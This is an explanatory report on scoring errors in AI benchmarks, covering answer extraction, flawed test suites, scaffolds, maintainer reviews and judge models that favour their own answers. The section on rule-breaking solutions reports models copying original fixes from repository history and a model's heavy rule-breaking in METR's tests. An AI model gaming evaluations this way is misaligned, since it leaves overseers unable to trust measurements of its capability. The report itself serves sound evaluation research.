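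The paper also reports how often the match and the human readers agreed, and the error rates can be calculated from that. The match rejected about 15% of FiD's right answers and 24% of ChatGPT-3.5's. It accepted about 1% of FiD's wrong answers and more than 8% of ChatGPT-3.5's. The match looks for the reference anywhere in the text, so it accepts long answers that mention the reference and then say something else, yet it still missed a larger share of ChatGPT-3.5's right answers. Another table in the paper gives different human scores, with FiD ahead, but those do not fit the agreement figures. On a second benchmark, TriviaQA, the match and the human readers ranked all five systems in the same order.

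### Math-Verify

Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) describes how much can go wrong in marking mathematics, even though most problems have one answer. The company, which hosts AI models, ran a public ranking of open models that included 1,324 of the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark. Each model saw five worked examples and had to end its solution with a fixed sentence, "Final answer is [ANSWER]. I hope it is correct." The scorer then took three steps, each of which could fail.

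The scorer marked a solution wrong if it couldn't find the answer. This happened when a model concluded that "he has 5 cars" and put the 5 in a box, as mathematicians do with a final result.

The scorer then had to parse the answer, which means turning the text into a mathematical object. One model followed the instructions and gave the equation 2x + 4y + z − 19 = 0, but the scorer read only part of it and recorded the answer as 0.

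Finally it had to compare the result with the reference. The old scorer did not accept 0.333333 as equal to 1/3.

In February 2025 Hugging Face replaced this scorer with a new one, Math-Verify, and re-evaluated all 3,751 submitted models. The average score rose by 4.66 points, or 61 problems, but the gains were uneven. Scores more than doubled for the Qwen models and nearly tripled for the DeepSeek models, which usually put their answers in a box that the old scorer could not read. On some algebra problems a few models gained almost 90 points. These differences greatly changed the top 20 in mathematics and moved some models up 200 places or more in the overall ranking, although its first four places stayed the same.

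Hugging Face's staff found the faults without having to read all of the nearly five million solutions. They noticed that Qwen's scores were far below the ones its developers had published, looked at the outputs, and changed the leaderboard with three lines of code. When a scorer fails in a regular way, reading a small number of outputs can reveal the pattern, and software can then apply the correction everywhere. But the correction covers only the failures that somebody has noticed. Hugging Face did not report a comparison of the new marks with human ones, so the size of the remaining error is unknown.

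### Answer extraction in 2026

Pattern-based scorers still have the problem. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues, 2026) tested 36 open models on 15 benchmarks and told each one to finish with "Final answer:" and its answer. A regular expression extracted the answer, and a matching rule suited to the task, such as Math-Verify for mathematics, compared it with the reference. The paper then compared the resulting marks with those of a large judge model, whose verdicts agreed with people's on 97.5% of a random sample of 3,212. The table shows how many points some models lost or gained under the pattern-based scorer.

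| Model | Type of task | Change in score | From not finding the answer | From not matching it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | Mathematics | −5.4 | −0.8 | −4.6 |
| Llama-3 70B | Mathematics | −30.4 | −29.0 | −1.4 |
| Qwen-3 32B | Multiple choice | −23.8 | −0.5 | −23.3 |
| Gemma-3 27B | Multiple choice | +0.1 | −0.1 | +0.2 |
| Gemma-3 27B | Questions on a passage | −28.7 | 0.0 | −28.7 |

Larger models usually follow formatting instructions better, but the largest Llama model broke the required format in more than 60% of its mathematics answers and fell 13 places in the ranking. The better comparison rule could not help because the scorer never found an answer to compare. Gemma followed the format perfectly on questions about a passage but still lost 28.7 points. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues explain that such models often write too much after "Final answer:", so the text fails to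 match. On multiple-choice tasks, Qwen-3 32B dropped about 18 places, while the small Gemma-3 4B rose by 6. These differences are many times larger than the judge's disagreement with people.

In the report on the language model *EuroLLM-22B* (2026), a person marked 100 answers from each of three models on each of four benchmarks, 1,200 in all. The table compares the person's percentages with those from a regular expression on three of the benchmarks.

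| Benchmark | Marked by | Llama-3.3 70B | Qwen-3 32B | Gemma-3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | Pattern | 57 | 59 | 82 |
| | Person | 92 | 90 | 93 |
| MMLU (multiple choice) | Pattern | 84 | 79 | 80 |
| | Person | 89 | 85 | 80 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder multiple choice) | Pattern | 56 | 59 | 59 |
| | Person | 66 | 73 | 59 |

On GSM8K, pattern matching put Gemma at least 23 points ahead, a lead that is significant in an unpaired test even with only 100 questions, but manual review put the three models within three points of each other. On MMLU-Pro, pattern matching showed a tie between Qwen and Gemma where manual review found a 14-point gap. On MMLU, Gemma and Qwen changed places, but the five-point gap is too small to be sure of with 100 questions. The prompts asked every model to write "the answer is X". Gemma followed this format more strictly than the others, which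 put their answers in bold, italics or a box, and the pattern failed to match some of these variations.

Number formats cause similar trouble across languages. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) examined a popular scorer for a multilingual mathematics benchmark. The scorer treats a full stop as a decimal point and drops the zeros after it, but German uses the full stop to separate thousands. If a model correctly answers one thousand in the German format, 1.000, the scorer converts it to 1 and marks it wrong. A model that uses English number formats in its German answers avoids this error.

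### Multiple-choice questions

Automatic scoring can misread even a single-letter multiple-choice answer. One common method checks which answer letter the model gives the highest probability as its first word, instead of reading a written answer. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) describes two ways this can fail. The most probable first word may not be an answer letter, because the model would begin with a phrase like "I believe the answer is A". Or the model may give "A" a high probability because it would begin a sentence with the article "A". Both failures are more likely in a model that tends to open with a sentence.

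The other method lets the model write freely and searches the text for a letter. The scoring code for MMLU-Pro, where the options run from A to J, first looks for "answer is" followed by a letter. If that fails, it can fall back on the last letter from A to J that stands alone, which may be the pronoun "I". *ABCD* (2026) used a similar chain of rules on the same benchmark. A manual review of its failed extractions found mostly formatting problems, such as missing spaces. Models that depart from the expected phrase more often have more of their marks decided by the fallback.

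Different evaluation toolkits also use different rules for the same benchmark. According to *Finding Answers in Thought Matters* (2025), the original MMLU code supports only the probability method. HELM, a widely used toolkit, cleans up the written answer and compares it with the reference, while OpenCompass mainly uses a model to score answers. Two published MMLU scores may differ for that reason alone, so they are comparable only if the same scorer produced both.

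### Whether format should count

All of this assumes that a right answer in the wrong format is still right, and not all evaluators agree. The *EuroLLM-22B* report argues that formatting belongs in tests of instruction following, and that differences as minor as bold type should have little influence on other tests. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) counts an answer as wrong if the scorer can't extract it, because such failures partly reflect how well the model follows instructions in the language of the test. Either standard is defensible, depending on the purpose of the comparison. Format may well matter to a company whose software reads the model's output automatically, but a comparison of mathematical ability should not count a bold 5 as an error.

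A model's score can depend mostly on how the evaluator treats unreadable answers. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), a study of cybersecurity benchmarks, Gemma-4 produced only two readable answers out of 1,000, and both were correct. Its score is 100% if the evaluator leaves out unreadable answers and 0.2% if they count as wrong. Neither score is a good measure of the model's knowledge of cybersecurity. On one task, different extraction rules disagreed on 30.4% of the outputs where at least one rule found an answer.

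A language model can replace the pattern that extracts answers. *LogicSkills* (2026) tested such an extractor on 100 responses to logic problems. After a human check of the doubtful cases, it reported one clear error and one ambiguous case, an accuracy of 98–99%. That is much better than the patterns above, but 100 responses are too few to show whether the remaining errors affect some models more than others.

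Better answer extraction does not always change how models rank. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* compared 16 models in English and Korean. The researchers worried that their scorer was missing answers written in Korean, so they improved the extraction rules until the failure rate was below 15% for every model, then rescored the Korean answers. Some models' scores changed, but the rankings in each category stayed almost the same, so the scorer probably did not cause the differences between the Korean and English rankings.

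## What goes wrong when tests and task graders score code and agents?

Most coding benchmarks use test suites, so a model's phrasing matters much less than it does in answer matching. Benchmarks for agents, which are models that carry out a task over many steps by running commands and editing files, often use a script that compares the final result with a stored one. Both methods still reject some right answers and accept some wrong ones, and some of these errors were discovered only when models became strong enough to trigger them.

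### CORE-Bench

CORE-Bench tests whether an agent can reproduce the results of a published scientific paper. In its hardest version, the agent gets the paper's code and data, installs the required software, runs the code, and answers questions about the output, such as which group has the highest median in a figure. The 45 tasks come from computer science, medicine and the social sciences. A Princeton-led team keeps a public leaderboard.

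*CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* (2025) recounts how the CORE-Bench team reported a score of 42% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in late November 2025, then announced 95% on 3 December. The score rose partly because the researcher Nicholas Carlini reran the benchmark with different software, and partly because mistakes he found in the grading were corrected.

Most of the difference came from the scaffold, the software that gives a model its instructions, runs its commands and returns the output. The team had used CORE-Agent, a scaffold it built to work with any model. When Carlini used Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding tool, instead, the score rose from 42% (19 tasks) to 78% (35 tasks).

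The rest came from correcting the marks. The team read Opus 4.5's answers to eight tasks and marked them all right. It also removed one task that needed a dataset from a web address that no longer worked. That left 42 right answers out of 44, or 95%. (Adding eight to 35 would give 43, so the script must already have accepted one of the eight or the task that the team removed.)

Only the second change corrected scoring errors. With the new scaffold, the model did different work and solved more tasks, so its true accuracy under the test conditions rose. Some of the 36-point gain from 42% to 78% may still come from undercounting in the CORE-Agent run, because both scores are automatic and the team did not regrade that run.

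Changing the scaffold can also alter a comparison between models, because it doesn't help them all equally. The table shows automatic scores on the 45 tasks.

| Model | CORE-Agent (%) | Claude Code (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33 | 47 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51 | 42 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44 | 62 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42 | 78 |

On CORE-Agent, Opus 4.1 leads Opus 4.5 by four tasks, a gap that could easily be due to chance. On Claude Code, Opus 4.5 leads by 16 tasks. The team was unsure why, but suggested that Anthropic had tuned its newer models to work with Claude Code, or that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions had helped weaker models and hindered stronger ones.

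### Undercounting that grows with capability

The team traced the wrong marks to two faults, one of which affected numerical answers. The team had run each paper's code three times and accepted any answer inside a 95% prediction interval, the range where a further run should fall if the results vary at random. With three runs, that interval extends about five standard deviations on either side of the mean. But some code gives exactly the same result every time, so the standard deviation is zero and the interval shrinks to a single number. The script then rejected answers that differed from that number only by a tiny rounding error.

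The other fault was that some questions had more than one right answer. *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, a follow-up by Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), gives examples. One paper's code writes an accuracy value unrounded to a text file and rounded in a chart. An agent that reported the value from the file was marked wrong because the reference answer came from the chart. In another task, two charts show the same quantity with different line colours, and the grading script accepted only one colour.

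When the team built the benchmark, the best agents scored around 20%. One of their most common failures was not resolving a conflict between software versions, so they seldom reached a right answer that the script could wrongly reject. Stronger agents finished the tasks, sometimes by a correct method that the team had not expected.

A stronger model loses more points to undercounting even if the undercount rate f, the share of right answers wrongly rejected, stays the same, because it has more right answers to reject. Based on the corrected marks, the script had rejected between 17% and 19% of Opus 4.5's right answers. At a rate of 18%, an agent with a true accuracy of 20% loses under 4 points, and one with a true accuracy of 95% loses 17. If f also rises with capability, because strong agents finish more of the badly specified tasks or find more unusual solutions, the measured gap between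 a strong model and a weak one shrinks further, and the order of two strong models could reverse.

The team concluded that its automatic grading was good enough for roughly the first 80% of the benchmark, but that the remaining tasks needed manual checks because agents often "fail" them because of grading faults. Other benchmarks have had similar faults. TauBench, a test of customer-service agents, counted empty responses as successes.

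### Which models the team regraded

The *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard has 49 entries, and only Opus 4.5 with Claude Code has a manually validated score beside its automatic one. Sonnet 4.5 with Claude Code, in second place, is 16 points behind on automatic scores (62% against 78%) but 33 points behind if its 62% is compared with Opus 4.5's corrected 95%. If Sonnet 4.5 had also solved all eight disputed tasks and been marked wrong on each, its corrected score would be about 82%. Regrading one model but not the others is a flaw in a review's design, because it can only help the regraded model.

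Nadgir and colleagues, several of whom belong to the leaderboard's team, later changed the benchmark for every agent. They used a language model to search the agents' logs for suspicious cases, then inspected the incorrect and flagged cases by hand. They found 15 faulty tasks, of which seven had grading errors, four were unsolvable, three had unclear or mistaken questions, and one had a wrong reference answer. They also found 20 tasks, four of them among the 15, where an agent could get the answer without reproducing the paper. In one, it could guess the label of a line in a chart from the plotting program's usual order of colours. Such shortcuts cause overcounting, and they too were hard to notice while agents were weak.

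The revised benchmark dropped 16 tasks and added 10, for a total of 39. Its scoring script allows for rounding and accepts more than one answer when more than one is correct. The table shows how three models scored on it.

| Model | CORE-Agent (%) | OpenCode (%) | Developer's own scaffold (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 82.1 | 82.1 | 89.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 82.1 | 92.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 51.3 | 84.6 | 94.9 |

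Opus 4.5 now solves three more tasks with Claude Code than with CORE-Agent, down from 16. It is unclear how much of the old gap came from faulty grading, because the tasks and the model's reasoning settings also changed.

In some comparisons, the scaffold still determines which model scores higher. Opus 4.6 leads GPT-5.4 by 49 points on CORE-Agent, but GPT-5.4 is one task ahead on the other two scaffolds. GPT-5.4 ran at a higher reasoning setting on OpenCode than on CORE-Agent or Codex CLI, OpenAI's scaffold. Much of its shortfall on CORE-Agent came from runs where it gave up on the paper's code and tried to read the answer off an image of a chart, which worked only about half the time. It read answers from images in 56% of its CORE-Agent runs and 1% of its Codex CLI runs. Accuracy can also differ between versions of the same scaffold. GPT-5.1's was about 40% higher on one release of Codex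 CLI than on a later one.

Nadgir and colleagues conclude that the effects of the model and the scaffold cannot be cleanly separated. Opus 4.5 gets the same score with CORE-Agent and OpenCode, but the outcomes differ on 12 of the 39 tasks, and Opus 4.5 can solve every task with at least one of its three scaffolds.

Scaffolds also affect scores on coding benchmarks. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, report that a custom scaffold raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 62.3% to 70.2%, and that a change of scaffold raised GPT-4o's from 23% to 33.2%. For one DeepSeek model, they measured 33% with their own tools, while the developer had reported 57.6%. Comparing two models' scores on such a benchmark therefore means comparing two combinations of model and scaffold.

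### Tests that reject correct code

SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark that Brand and Denain examined, was long the standard measure of coding ability. Each of its 500 problems is a real bug report or request from one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model sees the report and the project's code from before the fix, and writes a patch (a set of changes to the code). The scorer then runs the tests the developers wrote for the original fix, along with older tests that should still pass. The model never sees the tests, and its patch must pass all of them.

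OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to remove bad problems from an earlier version of the benchmark. Three engineers reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500. In June 2025 Brand and Denain reviewed 40 of the 85 problems that none of the five best entries on the leaderboard had solved, and judged 14 of the 40 invalid. They estimated that 5–10% of the 500 problems were still faulty.

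A larger audit, described in OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), gave a worse result. OpenAI took the 138 problems that its model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers independently reviewed each problem, and another team checked every fault they reported. OpenAI found that at least 59.4% of the 138 had flawed tests that reject correct patches.

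In 35.5% of the 138 problems, the tests required details of the original fix that a correct solution doesn't need. For example, the tests for one problem import a function called get_annotation, which the problem description doesn't mention, so a correct patch that gives the function another name fails immediately. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that wasn't in the description. One description covers a single bug, but the tests check for all three bugs that the original patch fixed. Another 5.1% had other faults.

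The 59.4% applies only to problems that o3 tended to fail. It comes to 82 problems, or 16.4% of the benchmark, which is a minimum because OpenAI did not audit the 362 problems outside that group. Overcounting is also most likely in those 362, since o3 usually passed them. Simply deleting the 82 would introduce a new bias, because o3 had trouble with all of them and its score would tend to rise more than a rival's.

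If every model failed the 82 problems, the faults would lower all their scores equally. But a model can pass an unfair test if it has memorized the original fix, and the projects and their fixes are public. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. One required a parameter called edit_only that the problem description doesn't explicitly ask for, and the model mentioned in its reasoning that Django, the software being fixed, had added it around version 4.1. Those 31 problems are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the best score's 6-point rise over the previous six months. A model that worked out its own correct fix would lose those points, so the undercount rate depends partly on each model's training data. OpenAI found signs of memorization in every leading model it tested but did not estimate how many points each one gained.

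OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and recommended a harder one, SWE-Bench Pro, which has 731 public problems, but later withdrew that recommendation. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of these problems as suspect, and two separate reviews then examined them. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of the 731 broken (27.4%), and human engineers, five to a problem, judged 249 broken (34.1%).

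These faults can raise scores as well as lower them. The engineers also found that tests for 9.4% of the benchmark covered so little of the requested feature that an incomplete patch could pass. The best pass rate had reached 80.3%, so even by the lower count of broken problems, the leading model must have passed some that OpenAI calls broken, amounting to at least 8% of the benchmark.

The company Datacurve has tried to measure both error rates. As VentureBeat reported in May 2026, it drew 30 SWE-Bench Pro problems at random, ran ten model configurations three times on each, and had a language model judge whether each patch solved the problem. The tests rejected 24% of the correct patches and accepted 8.5% of the wrong ones. If those rates were the same for every model, Youden's J would be about 0.68 and apparent gaps would be a third smaller than the true ones. But the rates are pooled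 over all ten configurations, which can hide differences between them. Datacurve also has an interest in the result, since it makes a competing benchmark that had much lower error rates in the same audit (1.1% and 0.3%, respectively).

### Patches that pass the tests and fail review

In March 2026 METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a study of the opposite error. It recruited four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, from three SWE-bench Verified projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest). They reviewed 296 patches by five models, much as they would review any proposed change, and either accepted each one or asked for changes. They did not know who or what had written a patch.

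Of the 296 patches, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests and 31 had failed. METR counted patches that failed the tests as rejections and used these 31 to check that assumption. They covered 27 problems, and a maintainer would accept a patch that had failed the tests on only one of them. With so few cases, the true share of such problems could be as high as 18%.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 patches by human developers, all of which the projects had accepted years earlier, and accepted 68% of them. METR treated this as the highest acceptance rate that good patches could get and divided each model's rate by it, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted gets 50%. After this adjustment, the maintainers' scores averaged 24.2 points below the automatic ones, with a standard error of 2.7. Without it, the gap is 34.9 points. The 68% baseline comes from only 47 patches, so its 95% interval is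 roughly 54% to 80%, and METR's error bars leave out this uncertainty. But the uncertainty is too small to explain the gap, which appeared in all three projects.

According to LeadDev, maintainers rejected between half and two-thirds of the test-passing patches, depending on the model. Two models with the same test score can therefore differ in how many of their patches maintainers accept. If each passed the tests on 60 of the 95 problems, and their rejection rates were at opposite ends of that range, one would have 30 patches accepted and the other 20, a difference of more than 10 percentage points.

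METR also converted the results into time horizons. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured by how long a skilled person would need, at which the model succeeds half the time.

| Model | Patches passing the tests (95 problems) | Time horizon by tests | Time horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 min | 2 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 min | 6 min |
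| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 min | 4 min |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 min | 2 min |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 min | 8 min |

GPT-5 ranks second on the tests but ties for last in the maintainers' reviews, which found its code quality substantially worse than the Anthropic models'. Claude 3.7 Sonnet moves from fourth on the tests to second in the reviews. The maintainers' ranking is only suggestive. Most of the benchmark's problems take a person less than an hour, so a horizon of two minutes is an extrapolation. With about 60 reviewed patches per model, even the difference between acceptance rates of one half and one third is only borderline significant (z is about 1.9). The near-tie between Opus 4, GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 on the tests is no better evidence that the three are equally useful.

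METR also asked whether the gap between automatic and maintainers' scores is growing. It fitted a straight line to the five models' scores by release date and found that the maintainers' scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automatic ones. The standard error is 5.5, so the difference is not significant at the usual 5% level. It also depends on which models and projects are included. Without GPT-5, which was not the best model on this benchmark at its release, the difference falls to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, the maintainers' scores rose faster than the automatic ones. METR calls the evidence for a growing gap weak. The newest model in the study dates from September 2025.

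An earlier, smaller METR study had similar results. In METR's *Research Update* (August 2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects that had taken human developers 1.3 hours on average. It passed the developers' tests 38% of the time. METR staff then read 15 of its patches and judged that none could be merged into the project without changes. Four of the 15 had passed all the tests, and the staff estimated that those four needed another 26 minutes of human work on average. The study covered only one model, so it doesn't show whether the tests would overstate another model's performance more or less.

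### Passing the tests and being ready to merge

Some of this disagreement comes from different standards rather than scoring error. Tests check whether the code does what it should, while maintainers also care whether it is readable, follows the project's conventions and is documented. All four test-passing patches in the August study lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. Only one had a fault in its core function, so the other three worked but were not ready to merge.

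METR's March study records the main reason for each rejection, which helps to separate patches that don't work from those that work but aren't mergeable. A patch that doesn't fix the problem, or that breaks something else, is an overcount by either standard, while one that works but is verbose or ignores the project's style is an overcount only if the comparison is about mergeable code. The mix of reasons differs by model. From Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 3.7 Sonnet, the acceptance rate rose, but so did the number of patches that passed the tests without properly fixing the problem. From 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4, the acceptance rate hardly changed, but many attempts that would once have failed the tests now failed only on code quality, which is progress if the comparison is about working code.

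Manual reviewers also apply different standards. The August reviewers counted missing tests as a fault, but METR told the March maintainers to ignore missing tests. The maintainers turned down about a third of the human patches that their own projects had accepted, although on average they rated those patches 90% of the way to being mergeable. OpenAI's engineers would count a working patch with an unexpected function name as correct, while a maintainer might send it back. This difference may partly explain why METR found so few good patches among those that failed the tests and OpenAI found so many faulty tests.

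METR does not claim that the models were incapable of mergeable work. They had one attempt each, whereas a human developer gets comments and revises, and better instructions might have prevented many of the complaints about style.

### Solutions that break the rules

An agent can also reach the expected result by a route that the task forbids, such as exploiting a flaw in the test environment. Evaluators then have to decide whether to count the attempt, and their decision affects some models far more than others. According to a talk summarised by AI Engineer (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 tried to recover the original fix from the project's stored history in 25% of cases on SWE-Bench Pro, and Opus 4.7 did so in 18%. The rate was about 1% for Google's Gemini models and zero for OpenAI's GPT models. The talk gave no figure for how many of these attempts succeeded. The testing firm Artificial Analysis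 dropped the benchmark from its rankings after finding that some models had copied solutions in this way, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

In June 2026 the decision determined the result of a whole evaluation. METR (2026) measured the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its own software tasks and detected more rule-breaking than in any public model it had tested with the same scaffold.

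| Treatment of rule-breaking attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range |

The Decoder notes that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had earlier reached at least 16 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol is behind it under METR's usual rule and far ahead under the other two rules. Even the usual rule doesn't establish that Sol is weaker, because Sol's interval includes 16 hours and only five of METR's 228 tasks are meant to take a person that long.

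Counting a rule-breaking attempt as a failure can underestimate the model, which might have solved the task honestly. Counting it as a success credits work that the model didn't do. Excluding these attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, which is why the interval is so wide. METR regarded none of the figures as a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models.

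## Do judge models err equally for every model they grade?

When a string match or test suite is unfair to one model, someone can usually find the line of code responsible. A judge model's mistakes are harder to trace because its verdict can depend on anything in the text it reads, including features unrelated to whether the answer is right.

### How a judge grades

In the simplest setup, the judge compares a model's answer with a reference answer to the same question and decides whether they agree. With a rubric, the judge decides whether the answer meets each criterion on a list. HealthBench, for example, has 48,562 criteria across 5,000 medical conversations. In a pairwise comparison, the judge reads two models' answers to the same question and picks the better one, and a model's score is the share of comparisons it wins.

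A judge responds to meaning, so it can accept paraphrases that a string match rejects, as BEM and InstructGPT did in Kamalloo and colleagues' test. But it also responds to an answer's length, organisation and tone, which differ between models. If any of these affects its verdict, its undercount and overcount rates will depend on which model wrote the answer.

### Length

Early judges tended to prefer longer answers. AlpacaEval, a benchmark of general instructions, used GPT-4 to compare each model's answers with a baseline model's, and models could raise their win rates by writing more. Dubois et al. (2024) introduced a length-controlled version, which fits a statistical model to the judge's choices and estimates what the win rate would be if both answers were equally long. This raised the benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two models' answers,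 from 0.94 to 0.98.

Recent judge models still rank longer answers higher. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight recent models answer 620 questions that physicians had asked in practice. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question, seeing them in random order and without the names of the models that wrote them. Doubling an answer's length was associated with a rank 1.3 places higher, after controlling for the question, the judge, the answer's position in the list and the model that wrote it.

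A longer medical answer may be more complete, and physicians had not finished reviewing these answers. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) includes human scores from three trained raters for each of 5,364 answers by nine older models. Its judge models also gave longer answers higher scores, but the link effectively disappeared once the analysis accounted for the human scores. The raters had liked the longer answers about as much as the judges did. A preference for length therefore counts as scoring error only where it goes beyond what reviewers would reward. If reviewers also overrate long answers, manual review won't expose the problem.

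### The judge's own answers

Evaluators often use a leading model as the judge, and it may grade its own answers or those of a closely related model. To separate favouritism from quality, Ansari and colleagues compared the rank each model gave its own answers with the average rank the other seven judges gave them. All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the others did, by 1.22 places on average. The table shows average ranks from 1 (best) to 8, calculated from the win rates and differences the study reports.

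| Model | Place by its own judge | Place by the other seven judges |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.4 | 3.7 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 2.8 | 4.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.8 | 4.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.7 | 4.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0 | 4.7 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 5.9 | 6.6 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.7 | 7.0 |

These differences are large enough to reverse a result. With Terra as the judge, Terra's answer beat Opus 5's on more than half of the questions, but with Opus 5 as the judge, Opus 5's answer beat Terra's on at least 95% of them. Hiding the models' names did not prevent this, and showing the names on 200 of the questions slightly reduced the effect, from 1.24 places to 1.15.

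The other judges' average could be wrong, though, and Sol could be right about its answers. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) avoided this problem by using tasks with checkable results. Twelve models wrote code for 177 programming problems, and the same twelve then read the code and predicted whether it would pass each of 5,685 tests. Running the tests showed which predictions were correct.

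GPT-5 was the most accurate judge, with 97% of its verdicts correct. But it was about 20 times as likely to wrongly pass code that failed a test when it had written the code itself as when an unrelated model had. This is partly because a strong model's mistakes are harder to spot. When Pombal and colleagues compared only answers of similar difficulty, the ratio was between 7 and 15 in three of four groups and zero in the easiest. A judge can be 97% accurate overall and still err much more on one model than on others. With twelve models contributing equally, a 3% error rate could in theory mean a 36% error rate on one of them and none on the rest.

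Not every judge favors its own answers. On the same coding task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 1.8 times as likely to excuse its own failures as other models', while Gemma 3 12B treated its own code and other models' about equally. On IFEval, which tests simple instructions such as avoiding commas, most of the twelve judges showed no statistically significant preference for their own answers.

Unequal judge errors can change the published gap between two models, as they did on HealthBench. The benchmark has no checkable truth, so Pombal and colleagues used the majority vote of five judges as the reference. Compared with that vote, GPT-5 as judge widened its own lead over Gemma 3 27B by 7.3 points on a 100-point scale, while Gemma as judge shifted the gap 6.4 points in its own favor. Switching between the two judges therefore changed the gap by nearly 14 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5, by contrast, scored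 GPT-5 slightly more generously than itself.

### Related models and familiar text

Judges also favour models from their own family. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) collected 9,312 pairwise verdicts from four families of open models, with no judge grading its own answers. Answers got 6.7 percentage points more support from judges in the same family than from other judges. The effect ranged from 3.4 points for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma. By comparison, the median gap between adjacent models in the top ten of length-controlled AlpacaEval was 1.09 points.

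One likely cause is that judges favour text they find predictable. On average, a judge gave each token (a word or part of a word) in its own family's answers about twice the probability it gave tokens in other families' answers, and controlling for this cut the measured family effect by 61%. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) also supports this explanation. Its ten judges assessed sets of story constraints that models had picked from a shared list, so there was no writing style to recognise. When authorship was hidden, the judges no longer preferred their own sets. Labelling a set as the judge's own or another's shifted the scores, regardless of which model had chosen it.

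Spiliopoulou and colleagues found a similar pattern using human scores as the reference. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own answers higher than the human ratings warranted, and the GPT and Claude judges also favoured models from their own families. Llama 3 8B scored its own answers too low. The inflation was small, but about as large as the 0.02-point difference between GPT-4o's and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average scores.

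Evaluators can reduce the problem by choosing a judge unrelated to either model or by using a panel. Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote of five judges from different families reduced self-preference but did not remove it. Awuni and colleagues found that the choice of panel changed 18.5% of pairwise results compared with a panel balanced across families. An unrelated judge is not necessarily neutral either. Mistral Large is related to neither Gemma nor Qwen, but it reversed their order in Fiedler's biology test.

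### Answers the judge cannot check

A judge that can't tell whether an argument is valid can assess little except how it reads. Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues tested this in *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), using the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, which require full proofs. Eleven models tried each problem four times, and two experts graded every solution. Three models then graded the same solutions and were given the marking scheme, a verified solution and an example of correct grading. The table shows the experts' average total out of 42 for six of the eleven models, and how many points each judge added to it.

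| Model that wrote the proofs | Experts' total | Added by o4-mini | Added by o3-mini | Added by Claude 3.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | 12.6 | −0.6 | +5.8 | +2.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.3 | +3.5 | +9.3 | +9.0 |
| o4-mini | 8.0 | +7.9 | +13.3 | +15.3 |
| Claude 3.7 | 1.5 | +0.5 | +17.5 | +16.9 |
| QwQ | 1.2 | +5.9 | +22.6 | +17.6 |
| o1-pro | 1.2 | +11.6 | +18.1 | +19.8 |

The judges o3-mini and Claude 3.7 overmarked all eleven models, and o3-mini gave its highest total to QwQ, which the experts had placed near the bottom. The third judge, o4-mini, was much closer to the experts, but its errors also varied from model to model. It scored DeepSeek-R1 almost exactly as they did and gave o1-pro 12.8 points instead of 1.2, which erased an 11-point gap between the two. Across all eleven models, o4-mini overmarked those made by OpenAI, its own developer, by 8.5 points on average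 and the others by 2.8. (The paper puts this bias at 41.3%, but its appendix defines that figure as a threshold for chance, so the grades are a safer guide.)

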